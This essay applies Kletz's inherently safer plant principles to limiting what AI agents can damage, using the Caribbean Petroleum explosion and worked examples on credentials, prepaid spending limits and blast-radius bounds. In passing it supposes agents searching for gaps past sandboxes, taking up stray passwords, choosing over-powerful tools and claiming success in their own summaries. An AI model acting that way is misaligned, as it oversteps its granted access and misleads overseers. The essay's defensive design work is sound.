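# Limiting effects, tolerating errors and showing status: four lesser-known principles of safer plant design applied to AI agents

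## What the four principles are and where they come from

Inherently safer design means removing or reducing a chemical plant's hazards instead of adding equipment to control them. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, set out the approach in the 1970s. Most engineers know it through four strategies, which mainly concern how much dangerous material a plant holds and how dangerous that material is. Kletz's own lists also included four other principles: limiting the effects of an accident, preventing one failure from setting off another, making equipment that tolerates mistakes and rough use, and making the plant's state easy to see. These principles are relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that act on other computers and services over many steps. An agent can do damage before anyone notices, and it can leave its operators unsure what it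 has done.

### From Flixborough to a slogan

Some engineers had always tried to avoid hazards, but as Kletz wrote in *Inherently Safer Plants* (1991), nobody studied the subject systematically until after the explosion at Flixborough, England, in 1974. The explosion killed 28 people and injured 36, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). The Flixborough plant oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, which it kept under pressure above its normal boiling point. When liquid leaks in that condition, it immediately forms a cloud of vapour and spray that can explode. The plant held a large amount of cyclohexane because only a little reacted on each pass and most of it circulated repeatedly.

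Kletz drew the lesson in a 1977 lecture titled "What you don't have, can't leak". He questioned storing large quantities of flammable or toxic material and asked whether processes really needed high temperatures and pressures. He argued that designers should first try to remove a hazard, then use safety systems only for what was left. He first called the idea "intrinsically safer", but later changed the word to "inherently" because electrical engineers already used "intrinsically safe" for equipment built for hazardous areas. The 1984 leak of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal, India, strengthened his argument. The chemical was an intermediate that was convenient but not essential to store, and many companies cut their stocks of it afterwards.

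The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an arm of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gave the four best-known strategies the names that most engineers now use:

- Substitute: use a less hazardous material or reaction.
- Minimize: hold so little of the hazardous material that it hardly matters if all of it escapes (Kletz's word was "intensification").
- Moderate: use the material in a milder form or under milder conditions, for example diluted or refrigerated (Kletz's "attenuation").
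- Simplify: leave out needless complexity, since every extra part can fail and gives somebody one more chance to make a mistake.

### The longer list

Kletz kept adding to his list for decades. The handbook *Process Plants* (Kletz and Amyotte, 2010) has one chapter on limitation of effects and another on "other ways of making plants friendlier", which covers avoiding knock-on effects, making incorrect assembly impossible, making status clear, tolerance of misuse and ease of control. The word "friendlier" comes from "user-friendly" in computing. Operators and maintenance workers cannot work all day without error, so a friendly plant tolerates their lapses.

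Designers can make incorrect assembly impossible by, for instance, giving the hoses for water, steam, nitrogen and air different connectors, so that no one can attach the wrong one. Ease of control means that the process needs little controlling. For example, waterworks can adjust the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. Nobody can then overdose the water, because the excess gas does not dissolve.

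Limitation of effects means designing so that the worst failure does little harm. Kletz meant changing the reaction conditions or limiting the energy available, not adding a protective device. Downes, Prior and colleagues (2020) describe a case at Honeywell in *Incorporating Inherently Safer Technology into a Corporate Risk Management Program*. One of its reactors ran a polymerisation that gave off heat and could run away if unreacted material built up. The designers fed it from "shot pots", vessels small enough that the reactor could withstand the pressure even if everything in a pot reacted at once. The reactor therefore needed no automatic temperature cut-out. Years later the site wanted to save labour by feeding the reactor directly from larger vessels. No one remembered why the pots were there, and neither the drawings nor the hazard study explained them. A safety review worked out their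 purpose before the change was made. Because this kind of limit works without anyone attending to it, people can easily forget why it is there and remove it.

A knock-on effect is a further failure caused by a first one, as when one burning tank ignites the next. The British regulator, HSE, treats such "domino effects" as the main concern in making a plant's layout inherently safer. Spacing tanks apart is the obvious way to limit them, but pipework can be designed to limit them too. Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety* (2015), by the ExxonMobil engineers Kelly Keim and Scott Ostrowski, describes a silo holding up to 80,000 pounds of aluminium chloride, a powder that reacts violently with water. Gas leaving the silo passed through a tower where a spray of water washed out the last of the powder. If the tower's drain blocked, water would fill the tower, back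 up along the gas line and reach the silo. The usual answer is a level sensor with an alarm and an automatic shut-off. The engineers instead put an open funnel in the water supply, well below the top of the silo, so that if the drain blocks, the water spills harmlessly out of the funnel before it can reach the powder. The funnel cost far less than the sensors would have.

Error tolerance is the ability of a design to withstand faults and mistakes without serious harm. In the same plant, a pipe often clogged with powder, and operators blew it clear with nitrogen at 140 pounds per square inch. If someone had left one valve open, that pressure would have burst the safety disc on a vessel upstream and scattered skin-burning powder over several acres. The plant cut the nearby supply to 75 pounds, too little to burst the disc, so the same mistake became harmless. A design that tolerates mistakes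 may not prevent a deliberate workaround, however. After hours of failing to clear a clog with the weaker supply, one operator joined two hoses together and brought in 140-pound nitrogen from further away.

Kletz called much of this "tolerance of misuse", a phrase that can mislead readers who come from AI. By misuse he meant poor installation, careless operation and neglected maintenance. In AI policy, "misuse" usually means deliberately using a system to do harm, such as committing fraud or building a weapon. Kletz's principle concerns honest mistakes and wear, so equipment that meets it may offer no protection against an attacker.

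Clear status means that an observer can see what state a system is in without having to trust a report. For example, an operator can see the level in a translucent plastic tank, which is suitable for liquids that do not burn. Kletz pointed out that the operator then does not have to rely on an instrument that may be out of order. Similarly, the stem of a rising-stem valve moves up as the valve opens, so anyone passing can see the valve's position, whereas a fixed-stem valve looks the same open or shut.

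### How four words absorbed the longer list

Limitation of effects was once one of the four best-known principles, which Kletz listed in his 1984 paper as intensification, substitution, attenuation and limitation of effects. Keim and Ostrowski recount how the Center for Chemical Process Safety later put his terms into plainer language for a wider audience. The Center made "simplify" the fourth term and widened "moderate" to cover facilities that reduce the impact of a release. In their list of the four strategies, Downes and colleagues note that "moderate" is "also called Attenuation and Limitation of Effects", and that "simplify" includes designs that forgive errors and is "also called Error Tolerance".

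Kletz does not seem to have minded the regrouping. In a passage quoted by the National Research Council, he and Amyotte wrote that the categories merge into one another and that what one engineer calls segregation, another may call limitation of effects. The regrouping also kept the ideas in use under other names. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, for example, explains "simplify" as making a plant more user-friendly and removing traps that lead people into error.

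Still, the merger probably explains why so few people outside the field have heard of these principles, and it creates a practical problem. A designer who has diluted a chemical can claim to have applied "moderate" without asking how bad the worst accident would now be, and one who has removed three valves can claim to have simplified without asking what happens when someone leaves the fourth open. Keim and Ostrowski could not place the funnel under any of the four strategies, so they coined the phrase "elegant design" for solutions like it. It clearly fits on Kletz's longer list, as a way of avoiding knock-on effects.

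### Four kinds of safety measure

Process engineers also sort safety measures into four kinds by what each needs in order to work. The examples here come from the National Research Council.

- An inherent measure changes the hazard itself. Water in place of a flammable solvent leaves nothing to catch fire.
- A passive measure is a barrier that works without acting. A dike, the wall around a storage tank, holds a spill simply by being there.
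- An active measure is a device that must act, such as a sprinkler or a controller that regulates the flow into a vessel.
- A procedural measure is a rule people must follow, for instance that an operator watches the level in a vessel and shuts off the feed when it gets too high.

Kletz used fire protection to show how active, passive and inherent safety differ. A water spray is active because somebody or something has to turn it on, and even then the valves may not open. Insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can take it down and forget to put it back. A material that cannot burn is inherently safer because it needs neither. Real designs do not always fit one category, and engineers disagree about what counts as inherent.

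Inherent and passive measures are generally the most reliable because they need the least watching. The National Research Council still advises designers to use all four kinds, since removing one hazard may introduce another and some hazards will always remain. It also notes that any safety measure may make the worst accident less likely, but inherent measures can more easily than the others limit how bad that accident could be, even if every other safeguard fails.

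The same principle can be applied through different kinds of measure. To limit the effects of a spill, a plant can keep less liquid on the site (inherent), build a dike (passive), install an automatic shut-off (active) or tell an operator to watch the gauge (procedural). A fuel terminal in Puerto Rico relied on dikes and on operators who watched the gauges but had no automatic shut-off, and both safeguards failed one night in 2009.

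### The Caribbean Petroleum explosion

The Caribbean Petroleum Corporation ran a fuel terminal with 48 storage tanks at Bayamón, near San Juan. On 21 October 2009 the tanker Cape Bruny docked with more than 11.5 million gallons of gasoline for the terminal. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes what followed in its final report, *Caribbean Petroleum Tank Terminal Explosion and Multiple Tank Fires* (2015).

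The only tank large enough for the whole cargo already held product, so the operators had to divide the gasoline among several smaller tanks, switching the flow from one to the next by hand. At 10 p.m. on 22 October they fully opened the valve on Tank 409. An operator read the gauge on the side of the tank, and his supervisor calculated that the tank would be full at 1 a.m. The 11 p.m. reading led to the same estimate, but the tank began to overflow before midnight.

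Gasoline gushed from six vents, struck a metal ring around the tank and broke into spray. By the Board's estimate, nearly 200,000 gallons escaped in 26 minutes, and the vapour spread over 107 acres. It caught fire at 12:23 a.m. and exploded about seven seconds later. The blast damaged some 300 homes and businesses up to 1.25 miles away, and 17 of the 48 tanks burned. Nobody died, and three people had minor injuries. The Board's times for the ignition and the end of the fires are 59 hours apart, but it says in one place that the fires lasted almost 60 hours and in another that they lasted 66.

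The reason the tank filled early is uncertain. The gauge may have given a false reading, or the ship may have pumped faster than the supervisor assumed. A floating roof inside the tank may also have failed, but the explosion destroyed the roof and the evidence. The Board analysed the accident as layers of protection all failing at the same time, and the same facts also fit under Kletz's headings.

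Status was unclear almost everywhere on the site. The transmitter that should have sent the level in Tank 409 to a computer in the operators' office had been out of service since the previous week while maintenance staff waited for parts. Such outages were so common that the operators did not trust the computer and had worked out filling times by hand for decades. The tank farm was so dark that they read the gauges by flashlight. The overflow began 26 minutes before the ignition, at about three minutes before midnight, and the operator on his hourly round came upon the vapour almost immediately. He smelled gasoline and radioed the dock to stop the flow. He and his supervisor then saw a white fog about three feet deep, but they could not see where it came from, and the supervisor was still driving around the site looking for the source when the vapour ignited.

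The valve that mattered most drained rainwater from the dike around Tank 409. Staff opened it after storms and were supposed to close it again. The inspection log for 22 October recorded it as closed, but when investigators poured water into the dike after the accident, the water ran out through the open valve. The valve had a fixed stem, so the only way to learn its position was to turn it. Operators usually checked the drain valves by looking at them from a passing vehicle, so the people who logged this one as closed could not see its position.

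That open drain also defeated the main feature meant to limit the effects of a spill. Gasoline ran through the storm drains to a pond at the wastewater plant instead of staying beside the tank. The fire started at the pond, where the gasoline could evaporate from a wide surface and electrical equipment did not have to be safe around flammable vapour. Vapour was also drifting downhill across the site, so a closed drain might not have prevented the explosion, though the Board counts the open valves as a major contributor to the spread. Nothing else on the site kept a spill small. The ship was delivering about 7,000 gallons a minute, only its crew controlled the rate, and the terminal's planners had told the operators to fill the tanks to the maximum.

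The terminal had very little tolerance for error. The supervisor's three-hour forecast was about an hour too long, which was enough for Tank 409 to overflow. The tank had no independent high-level alarm and no automatic shut-off. A 2006 U.S. Department of Energy assessment put the cost of fully automated alarms and shut-offs at $12,000 to $18,000 a tank. Errors were a real risk, since company records showed 15 spills and overfills between 1992 and 1999 and three more after 2005. But adding a device would not have guaranteed safety. In December 2005, a tank at Buncefield, England, also overflowed with gasoline and the vapour exploded. That tank had an independent switch to stop the filling, but neither the switch nor the gauge was working.

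The knock-on effects began when the explosion set 11 tanks alight at once, and the fire kept spreading. Caribbean Petroleum's staff and the local firefighters had trained for a fire in one tank. They had too little foam and equipment for more, and the fires went out only after a specialist company joined the effort. This training matched the federal rules of the time, which required facilities like this one to plan for a worst case but did not require that case to include releases from several tanks.

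The case illustrates how the four failures made one another worse. If people driving past could have seen that the drain was open, somebody might have closed it, and a closed drain would have kept more of the gasoline away from the pond. But accidents are easy to sort under headings in hindsight, and one case cannot prove that a designer using Kletz's list would have prevented this one.

### From chemical plants to AI agents

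An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment service. A language model produces text, and a second program looks in that text for requests, known as tool calls, to do things like read a file, send an email or pay an invoice. The second program carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. Tool calls let the model's text have direct effects without someone else having to act on it, and some tools allow a wide range of actions. For example, an agent with access to a shell, the program through which people type commands to a computer, can do most of what a person at that keyboard could do.

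An agent usually needs a credential (a key, token or password) to act on a service. The service checks the credential but generally doesn't check whether the action is related to the agent's task, so a credential that opens more than the task requires puts all of it within the agent's reach. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. Its role in the design is similar to a dike's, and it has the same weakness. People make openings in a sandbox for good reasons, such as letting the agent install software or look something up, and an opening that everyone believes is shut can go unnoticed until something gets out.

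Suppose a company asks an agent to delete outdated files from its online storage and gives it a credential that also covers the backups. The agent misjudges which files are outdated. How much the company loses depends on design decisions made before the agent started. A credential without rights over the backups would have limited the effects. If other programs depend on the deleted files and begin to produce wrong invoices, the failure has spread. A storage service that keeps deleted files for a month tolerates the error. The service's own record of deletions shows what happened more clearly than the agent's closing summary, in which the agent may report success.

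The comparison is imperfect because an agent that meets an obstacle may try another route, like the operator with his two hoses, whereas gasoline only runs downhill. A barrier that would hold a liquid for decades may therefore not hold an agent. Kletz wrote his principles for chemical plants. The questions in the table adapt them to agents and are not an established checklist in either field.

| Principle | Example in a plant | Question about an AI agent |
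|---|---|---|
| Limitation of effects | A feed vessel too small to hold a dangerous charge | If the agent did the most harmful thing its access allows, how bad would the result be? |
| Avoiding knock-on effects | An open funnel that spills water before it can reach the silo | If the agent fails, or something it depends on fails, what else fails as a consequence? |
| Error tolerance | Nitrogen at a pressure too low to burst the safety disc | If the agent or a person makes a mistake, can someone put it right before it does serious harm? |
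| Clear status | A translucent tank that shows its own level | Can an observer tell what the agent is doing, and what it has done, without relying on the agent's own account? |

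## Telling a built-in limit from an added safeguard

A designer can usually limit the damage an agent can do in several ways, some far more dependable than others. Kletz wanted engineers to limit effects through the process itself, "not by adding something on". The Center for Chemical Process Safety, in a definition that the National Research Council reprints, calls a process inherently safer only if the reduction in its hazards is "permanent and inseparable". Dennis Hendershot, a consultant to the Center, put this more practically in the magazine CEP (2012), writing that nobody can defeat an inherent measure without changing the process.

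One of Kletz's examples is a reactor built as a long thin tube instead of a large pot. In theory, a tube with a two-inch bore can carry 20,000 tonnes of product a year. If it breaks, the chemicals can escape only as fast as a two-inch hole allows. A pot with an automatic shut-off valve might leak less when the valve works, but the valve can stick.

### Three questions to ask of a safeguard

Few limits on AI agents are as clear-cut as the width of a tube. The questions below adapt the engineers' definitions into a test for a single safeguard. They have no official standing in either field.

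- What must still work for the limit to hold?
- Who can remove it, and would anyone notice?
- How bad is the worst case once it has failed?

The question of what must work is sometimes hard to answer. Kletz mentions a plant that copied an older one exactly, except that its floors were 10 feet apart instead of 8. The extra height was just enough to stop fluid from circulating by natural convection, so the new plant ran less efficiently. Nothing dangerous happened, but the original plant had depended on its floor spacing, which the people who copied it evidently thought was unimportant.

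The question about removal matters because even a good limit can disappear, as Honeywell's forgotten shot pots nearly did.

The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) defines inherent measures to include reducing a hazard until its consequences are tolerable. A design can therefore qualify even if it keeps a small amount of something dangerous. This is useful for agents, since an agent needs some access to be of any use.

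### A spending limit built three ways

Suppose a company lets an agent order office supplies and wants it to spend no more than $500 a month. The company's credit card has a limit of $20,000. The company could give the agent the card and write the $500 limit into its instructions. It could also give the agent the card but send every payment through a checking service, a separate program that adds up the month's spending and rejects any payment that would bring the total above $500. Or it could give the agent a prepaid account with $500 in it instead of the card.

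| Where the limit is | What must work | Who can remove it | Possible loss once it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions (procedural) | The model must keep count and comply | Anyone who can edit the instructions or get misleading text in front of the agent | $20,000 |
| A checking service (active) | The service must run, see every payment and add correctly | Whoever administers the service, which may include the agent if its credential is too broad | $20,000 |
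| The balance of a prepaid account (closest to inherent) | The provider must refuse payments once the money is gone | Whoever can add money or connect another account | Any overdraft, plus whatever money someone has connected |

The instruction is the easiest of the three to defeat, because nothing outside the model stops a payment that exceeds the limit. The model may add up many small orders incorrectly or leave delivery charges out of the total. A supplier's web page may also falsely state that the company has raised the limit, and the model may act on this.

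A checking service doesn't depend on the model's arithmetic or judgment, but it can fail in other ways. If its programmers let payments through whenever it takes too long to respond, an outage removes the limit. Two orders that arrive at the same moment may both pass because neither is in the running total yet. A merchant that has stored the card number for a subscription may be able to charge it without going through the service. After any of these failures, the rest of the $20,000 can be spent, just as it could with no limit.

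The prepaid account is different because the company never gave the agent access to the $20,000. The limit is still not fully inherent, because it relies on the payment provider's computers to refuse the 501st dollar, whereas excess carbon dioxide at a waterworks fails to dissolve whatever anyone does. Several ordinary decisions would also defeat the limit. Turning on automatic top-ups would connect the agent to the company's bank account. Ten agents with $500 each could spend $5,000. An agent allowed to accept a supplier's terms by email could commit the company to pay an invoice later, regardless of the account's balance.

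The balance also limits only one hazard, overspending, so an agent with $20 left can still send a supplier the company's confidential price list. As Hendershot points out in CEP, engineers can call a process inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard.

The company could use all three together. It could tell the agent to stop at $400, set the checking service's limit to $450 and load the account with $500. The instruction and the service would then deal with most mistakes early, and the balance would limit the loss to $500 if both failed.

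### Disputed cases in process safety

Process engineers disagree about where inherent safety ends. The National Research Council classes a dike as passive. Ellis's *Making Facilities Safer by Design* lists "segregation", meaning either distance or a physical barrier between a hazard and people, among inherent safety principles based on HSE guidance, so a dike could count as inherent. *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design* (Murphy and Ackroyd, 2024) also counts distance as inherent, and notes that the consequences at Flixborough would have been much less severe if the control room had been further from the plant. Kletz and Amyotte, who counted limitation of effects as inherent, remarked that one engineer's segregation may be another's limitation of effects, which is consistent with either classification.

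People also disagree about how to classify a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction. Ellis puts a vessel built to withstand the highest credible pressure under "elimination", the top category on his list. Others call it passive because the high pressure still occurs and the steel only contains it. In *Safe Design* (2006), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson wanted hazards "excluded rather than just enclosed", so he ranked running a reaction at low temperature and pressure higher than running it under harsher conditions in a vessel built to withstand them. Hendershot thought the label was unimportant as long as the design was appropriate.

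The three questions separate these cases better than the labels do. Distance protects people without depending on anything else to work, but Nancy Leveson (2006) warns in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, a set of lecture notes for engineers, that keeping a hazard isolated from people is very hard over time. A dike works only if its walls are sound and its drain is closed, and at Bayamón the drain was open.

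A strong vessel's protection depends on its steel staying sound. Ellis describes a 2012 accident at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, where corrosion caused a hot carbon-steel pipe to fail. The vapour cloud covered 19 people, who narrowly escaped before it ignited. Chevron knew about this type of corrosion, but its hazard analysis team had not recognised the danger. A corroded vessel may burst at the pressure it was meant to contain, a risk that is absent if the reaction never builds up pressure.

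Hendershot is probably right that the label rarely matters to a competent designer, but it can matter to a regulator. New Jersey and Contra Costa County, California, require hazardous plants to consider inherently safer processes, and a company that can call its existing walls inherent has less reason to look for anything better.

An agent's sandbox encloses a hazard, as a dike does. Leaving a credential out of the sandbox rules out one kind of harm, provided that the agent can't get the credential elsewhere. A supplier could likewise be tempted to call both protections "built-in", although only the sandbox depends on a barrier holding.

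### Does the test carry over to software?

Every boundary in software is something a programmer added. A permission is a line in a configuration file, a prepaid balance is a number in a database, and a person with the right access can change either in seconds. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses the underlying problem, which Leveson calls "the curse of flexibility". People assume that software, unlike a machine, has no physical constraints, so they keep making it more complex until nobody fully understands what it should do. If a built-in limit must be "permanent and inseparable", perhaps nothing in software qualifies.

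That is largely true, but it does not make all software limits equal. Under the Center's definition, one process can be inherently safer than another, but no process is inherently safe. Software limits also differ in what happens when somebody makes a mistake. Leveson notes that railway engineers keep unused signals at danger, so a train can pass only after someone deliberately clears the signal. Similarly, an agent that starts with no credentials ends up with too little access if somebody forgets a step. An agent that starts with an administrator's credential and a list of forbidden actions ends up with too much access if somebody forgets an entry.

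Physical limits are sometimes available too. Leveson warns that designers who bring in computers may remove physical interlocks, which prevent dangerous sequences of actions, and that a plant may still need them to protect against software errors. A company could keep one copy of its backups on a disk that it unplugs after use. An agent cannot delete those files while the disk is unplugged, whatever its permissions.

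The objection does show that the question about removal needs more attention in software than in a plant. Replacing a shot pot takes a work crew and a safety review, whereas someone may be able to raise a spending limit with one command, possibly without anyone noticing.

A more serious objection is that an agent, unlike gasoline, may search for a way past a barrier. It can try a dozen routes and needs only one to work. Engineers can use records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will break, but they have no comparable figure for how often an agent will find a gap its designers missed, and a more capable model may make any such figure out of date.

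This objection is strong against barriers but weaker against leaving things out, because an agent can't reach something that isn't there, however hard it searches. Similar reasoning applies to deliberate attacks on chemical plants. A saboteur can disable an alarm or breach a dike but can't release a chemical that the site doesn't hold. According to the National Research Council, the U.S. Department of Homeland Security became interested in inherently safer processes because it feared that terrorists would release chemicals on purpose.

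Designers of nuclear weapons must also consider sabotage. Leveson explains that they consider it impractical to protect a weapon's whole communication system against every credible abnormal condition, so they isolate the critical parts and keep the weapon unable to fire, for instance by removing its ignition device. They also require a signal so complex that an accident is unlikely to produce it.

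It is harder to guarantee that something is out of an agent's reach than that a chemical is absent from a plant. A company may withhold its bank credential from an agent, but the agent may be able to read a shared folder where an employee once saved a copy. Designers should therefore ask what must still work, assuming that something is looking for gaps. They shouldn't rely on the agent having no reason to look in the folder, because an agent, unlike gasoline, can search.

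Designers also cannot simply remove an agent's ability to search for another route when one fails, because that ability is a large part of why people use agents. Hendershot gives the example of gasoline, which is hazardous for the same reason it is useful. A refinery cannot make gasoline that will not burn, but it can keep less of it in the process at any time. Similarly, the company can more easily reduce what the agent can reach by those routes.

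System safety researchers make a different objection, that safety is not a property of individual parts. They study how accidents arise from interactions among machines, software, people and organisations. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that nobody can call an AI model safe in isolation, and he criticises developers who take a model as given and add software to filter its outputs. A reliable part can still do harm, as when accurate facial recognition helps someone persecute a minority, and unreliable weather forecasts can be acceptable in aviation because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. On this view, every safeguard in a dangerous system could pass a test that examines one safeguard at a time.

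System safety researchers and process engineers agree that designers should first try to eliminate hazards. Leveson tells designers to then make hazards less likely, control them, and finally reduce the damage. One of her examples, nitroglycerine production, could have come from Kletz. Manufacturers used to make nitroglycerine in large batches that spent two hours in the reactor, and now make it in a small continuous reactor where it stays for two minutes. Dobbe reaches a conclusion similar to Kletz's "substitute" when he suggests that people should use simpler models instead of general-purpose AI in many safety-critical settings.

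The complaint still exposes a weakness in the test, because organisations change after the designers leave. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. The prepaid account could drift this way. The agent's orders begin to fail near the end of each month, so an employee raises the balance to $2,000. A few months later, another turns on automatic top-ups to save time. Nothing has broken, and each change was sensible on its own, but the account no longer limits the agent's spending.

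Dobbe also says that whoever controls a process needs an accurate picture of it. Accidents often happen when the picture no longer matches the process. A manager who believes that the agent can lose only $500 will approve tasks that she would refuse if she knew about the top-ups. To catch this problem, somebody has to keep asking the question about removal. Each limit should have one named owner and a written record of why it exists. Leveson recommends recording the reasons for a design from the start, so that people can analyse later changes properly.

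Some harms still fall outside the test. Dobbe discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used a system that classified people by risk and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell into heavy debt, and some had to sell their homes. The harm came from how officials used the classifications and from the lack of proper ways to contest them. Tightly limiting the system's access to other computers would not have prevented any of this harm.

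### Earlier uses of engineering principles in machine learning

Other researchers have carried safety engineering over to AI, though mostly from a more general list than Kletz's. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the engineering literature and sorted them into four categories:

- Inherently safe design: exclude the hazard.
- Safety reserves: make things stronger than they should need to be, like a bridge that can bear twice its expected load.
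- Safe fail: make sure that a system remains safe when it fails, like a train that stops if the driver lets go of a handle.
- Procedural safeguards: use measures outside the equipment, such as training and audits.

They explained these principles partly through the difference between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. Hansson had already illustrated this difference with the example of an unsinkable ship. A good engineer includes lifeboats even if calculations show that they are not worth their cost, because the calculations may be wrong. The argument suits AI agents well because nobody has good probabilities for what they will do.

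Kush Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied the four categories to machine learning models that make predictions, such as whether a patient has a disease or a borrower will repay a loan. He worried that a model could learn accidental patterns in its training data and then fail on people who differ from those in the data.

For inherently safe design, Varshney proposed using models that people can interpret and removing inputs with no causal connection to the outcome. People could then find accidental patterns and take them out. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) added a restriction that Kletz would have recognised: explaining and repairing an opaque model afterwards does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses.

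He defines safety reserves mathematically. Let R(h, θ) be the expected loss of a model h under conditions θ that the designer does not know, and let B(θ) be the expected loss of the best model for those conditions. The designer chooses h to keep the largest value of R(h, θ) / B(θ) small across all the conditions that might occur. For example, if a diagnostic model is wrong about 6% of patients at a hospital where the best model would be wrong about 3%, the ratio is 2. Because the largest ratio is what counts, a good average over all hospitals does not make up for a high ratio at one of them.

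For safe fail, Varshney suggested letting the model decline to predict and pass the case to a person. Models usually decline when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers. Varshney noted that a very unusual case may lie far from the boundary because the model has seen nothing like it, so he recommended sending rare cases to a person regardless of their distance from it. His procedural safeguards included software that helps people avoid mistakes when they set up a model, and open code and data that outsiders can audit.

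Later authors found inherent safety the hardest category to use. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied Varshney's scheme to self-driving cars. It judged inherently safe AI to be far off and focused on safety margins and safe failure instead.

That judgment makes sense if inherent safety has to come from the model. Varshney's proposals mainly make a wrong prediction less likely, or hand a doubtful one to a person. They do not address what a model could reach or how much it could spend, which was reasonable for a model whose only output was a prediction. None of the four categories is specifically about stopping one failure from causing another or showing what state a system is in, although interpretable models and audits help show that state. For an agent, the size of the loss depends heavily on things outside the model. A company whose purchasing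 agent used a fully interpretable model could still lose $20,000 if the agent had the card.

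## Working out the worst an agent could do

The purchasing agent with the company's credit card could lose at most $20,000, the card's limit. The worst case is harder to work out for most agents, because they may hold several credentials for different services and come across others while they work. An agent's blast radius is everything it could damage, disclose or spend with the access it has or can obtain, whatever its task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term slightly more narrowly, for what one mistake or compromise can reach before the agent needs a new authorisation. It lists what determines the radius, including credentials, file permissions, network routes and services that will act on the agent's behalf.

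An online shop might have an agent that handles 2,000 customer messages, or tickets, a day. The agent makes 600 refunds a day averaging $40, for a total of $24,000. Its payment credential works for any of the shop's 150,000 past orders, which average $60. If the payment service refuses to refund the same order twice, the agent can refund up to $9 million in all, or 375 times its normal daily total.

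### Six steps

A designer can map an agent's blast radius in this order:

1. List every credential the agent holds.
2. Add the credentials it could find in files, in its memory or in connected services.
3. Write down what each credential lets its holder read, change, delete, send or spend.
4. Follow the chains: repeat steps 2 and 3 for everything that has just come within reach, until nothing new appears.
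5. Mark what nobody can undo.
6. Estimate the detection time, which runs from the start of a harmful action to the moment someone stops it.

At the shop, the first step yields a list of three credentials, for the ticket system, the order database and the payment service. The agent can read the order database but not change it. But suppose an engineer once pasted the database administrator's password into an internal ticket. The agent can read that ticket, so the password goes on the list too. With it, the agent could alter or delete every order record. The database might also contain a key to the shop's mailing service, which would let the agent email every customer.

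Security researchers do the same with graphs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, describes methods that represent permissions as a network and count every resource an account can reach through it. The search normally ends because a company has a finite number of passwords and keys. A service that issues new credentials is an exception, and the designer should list it as granting every credential it could issue.

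Some agents pass parts of a task to other agents, which creates another kind of chain. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a limit for this case. An agent p has permissions S(p), which cover a set of resources R(S(p)). Each resource r has a harm score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. The agent also has a ceiling, β_max(p), and β_consumed(p) is the part of it already used up. Its maximal blast radius is:

BR_max(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_consumed(p)}

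In words, the radius is every resource that the agent's permissions cover and whose score fits within the remaining budget. With a ceiling of 0.5 and 0.3 already used, an agent could still access a test database scored 0.1 but not a live one scored 0.4. Permissions and remaining budget can only shrink as agents pass them to sub-agents, so no sub-agent has a larger radius than the agent that started it. That proof covers only permissions that agents pass to one another. It doesn't cover access that a sub-agent gains by finding a password in a ticket, so the designer still has to do the search in step 2.

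For step 5, the shop would mark refunds as very hard to undo, since it would have to ask thousands of customers to send money back. It would also mark anything the agent emails to an outsider. A wrongly labelled ticket would need no mark because an employee can relabel it.

Step 6 depends on who would notice. Customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but few will complain about getting a refund they did not expect. The shop may therefore rely on an employee who checks the totals each morning, and that employee must also know how to cancel the credential. The estimate should cover the longest gap between checks, including weekends and holidays.

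### Why the list starts from access

Listing the order database's administrator password is worthwhile even if the agent's job is to answer customers, because a task describes what someone wants the agent to do and doesn't limit what it can do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. This shows that an agent may use more access than its task needs, but the test concerned the choice of tools, so it doesn't measure how often an agent will go looking for stray passwords.

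A list that starts from the task also tends to repeat the designer's assumptions. A designer who asks what a refund agent does will think of refunds that are too large or go to the wrong customer. Asking what the payment credential can do shows that the agent could also refund the other 149,400 orders, which it has no reason to refund today.

### A ceiling on the loss

The map leads to a simple bound:

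loss ≤ the smaller of total reach and (maximum loss rate × detection time)

The agent can lose at most what it can reach, or its fastest rate of loss multiplied by the time before someone stops it, whichever is less.

Suppose the shop's payment service accepts one refund a second. At an average of $60 an order, the agent could refund $216,000 an hour, so if somebody stops it after three hours, the loss will be about $648,000. If it starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody stops it until 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later, the rate multiplied by the time gives $13.4 million. But the agent can reach only $9 million, so that is the bound.

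The three-hour figure uses an average, so it is not quite a worst case. The shop would lose more if the agent happened to refund the most expensive orders first. For a strict bound, the shop can add up the prices of its 10,800 most expensive orders, which is as many as the agent could refund in three hours. Using $24,000 a day as the maximum rate would be a bigger mistake, because the agent normally refunds that much and nothing prevents it from going faster.

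The shop can calculate this bound without estimating how often the agent makes mistakes, which is useful because nobody has a reliable estimate. The $9 million would stay the same if the shop changed the model or rewrote its instructions, although a model better at searching might find credentials the old one missed.

Inherently safer plants have a similar limit. The National Research Council notes that such a process can offer an "absolute upper bound" on how much escapes from the site, even if the entire stock is released in the worst weather. For an agent, everything it can reach is the equivalent of the stock.

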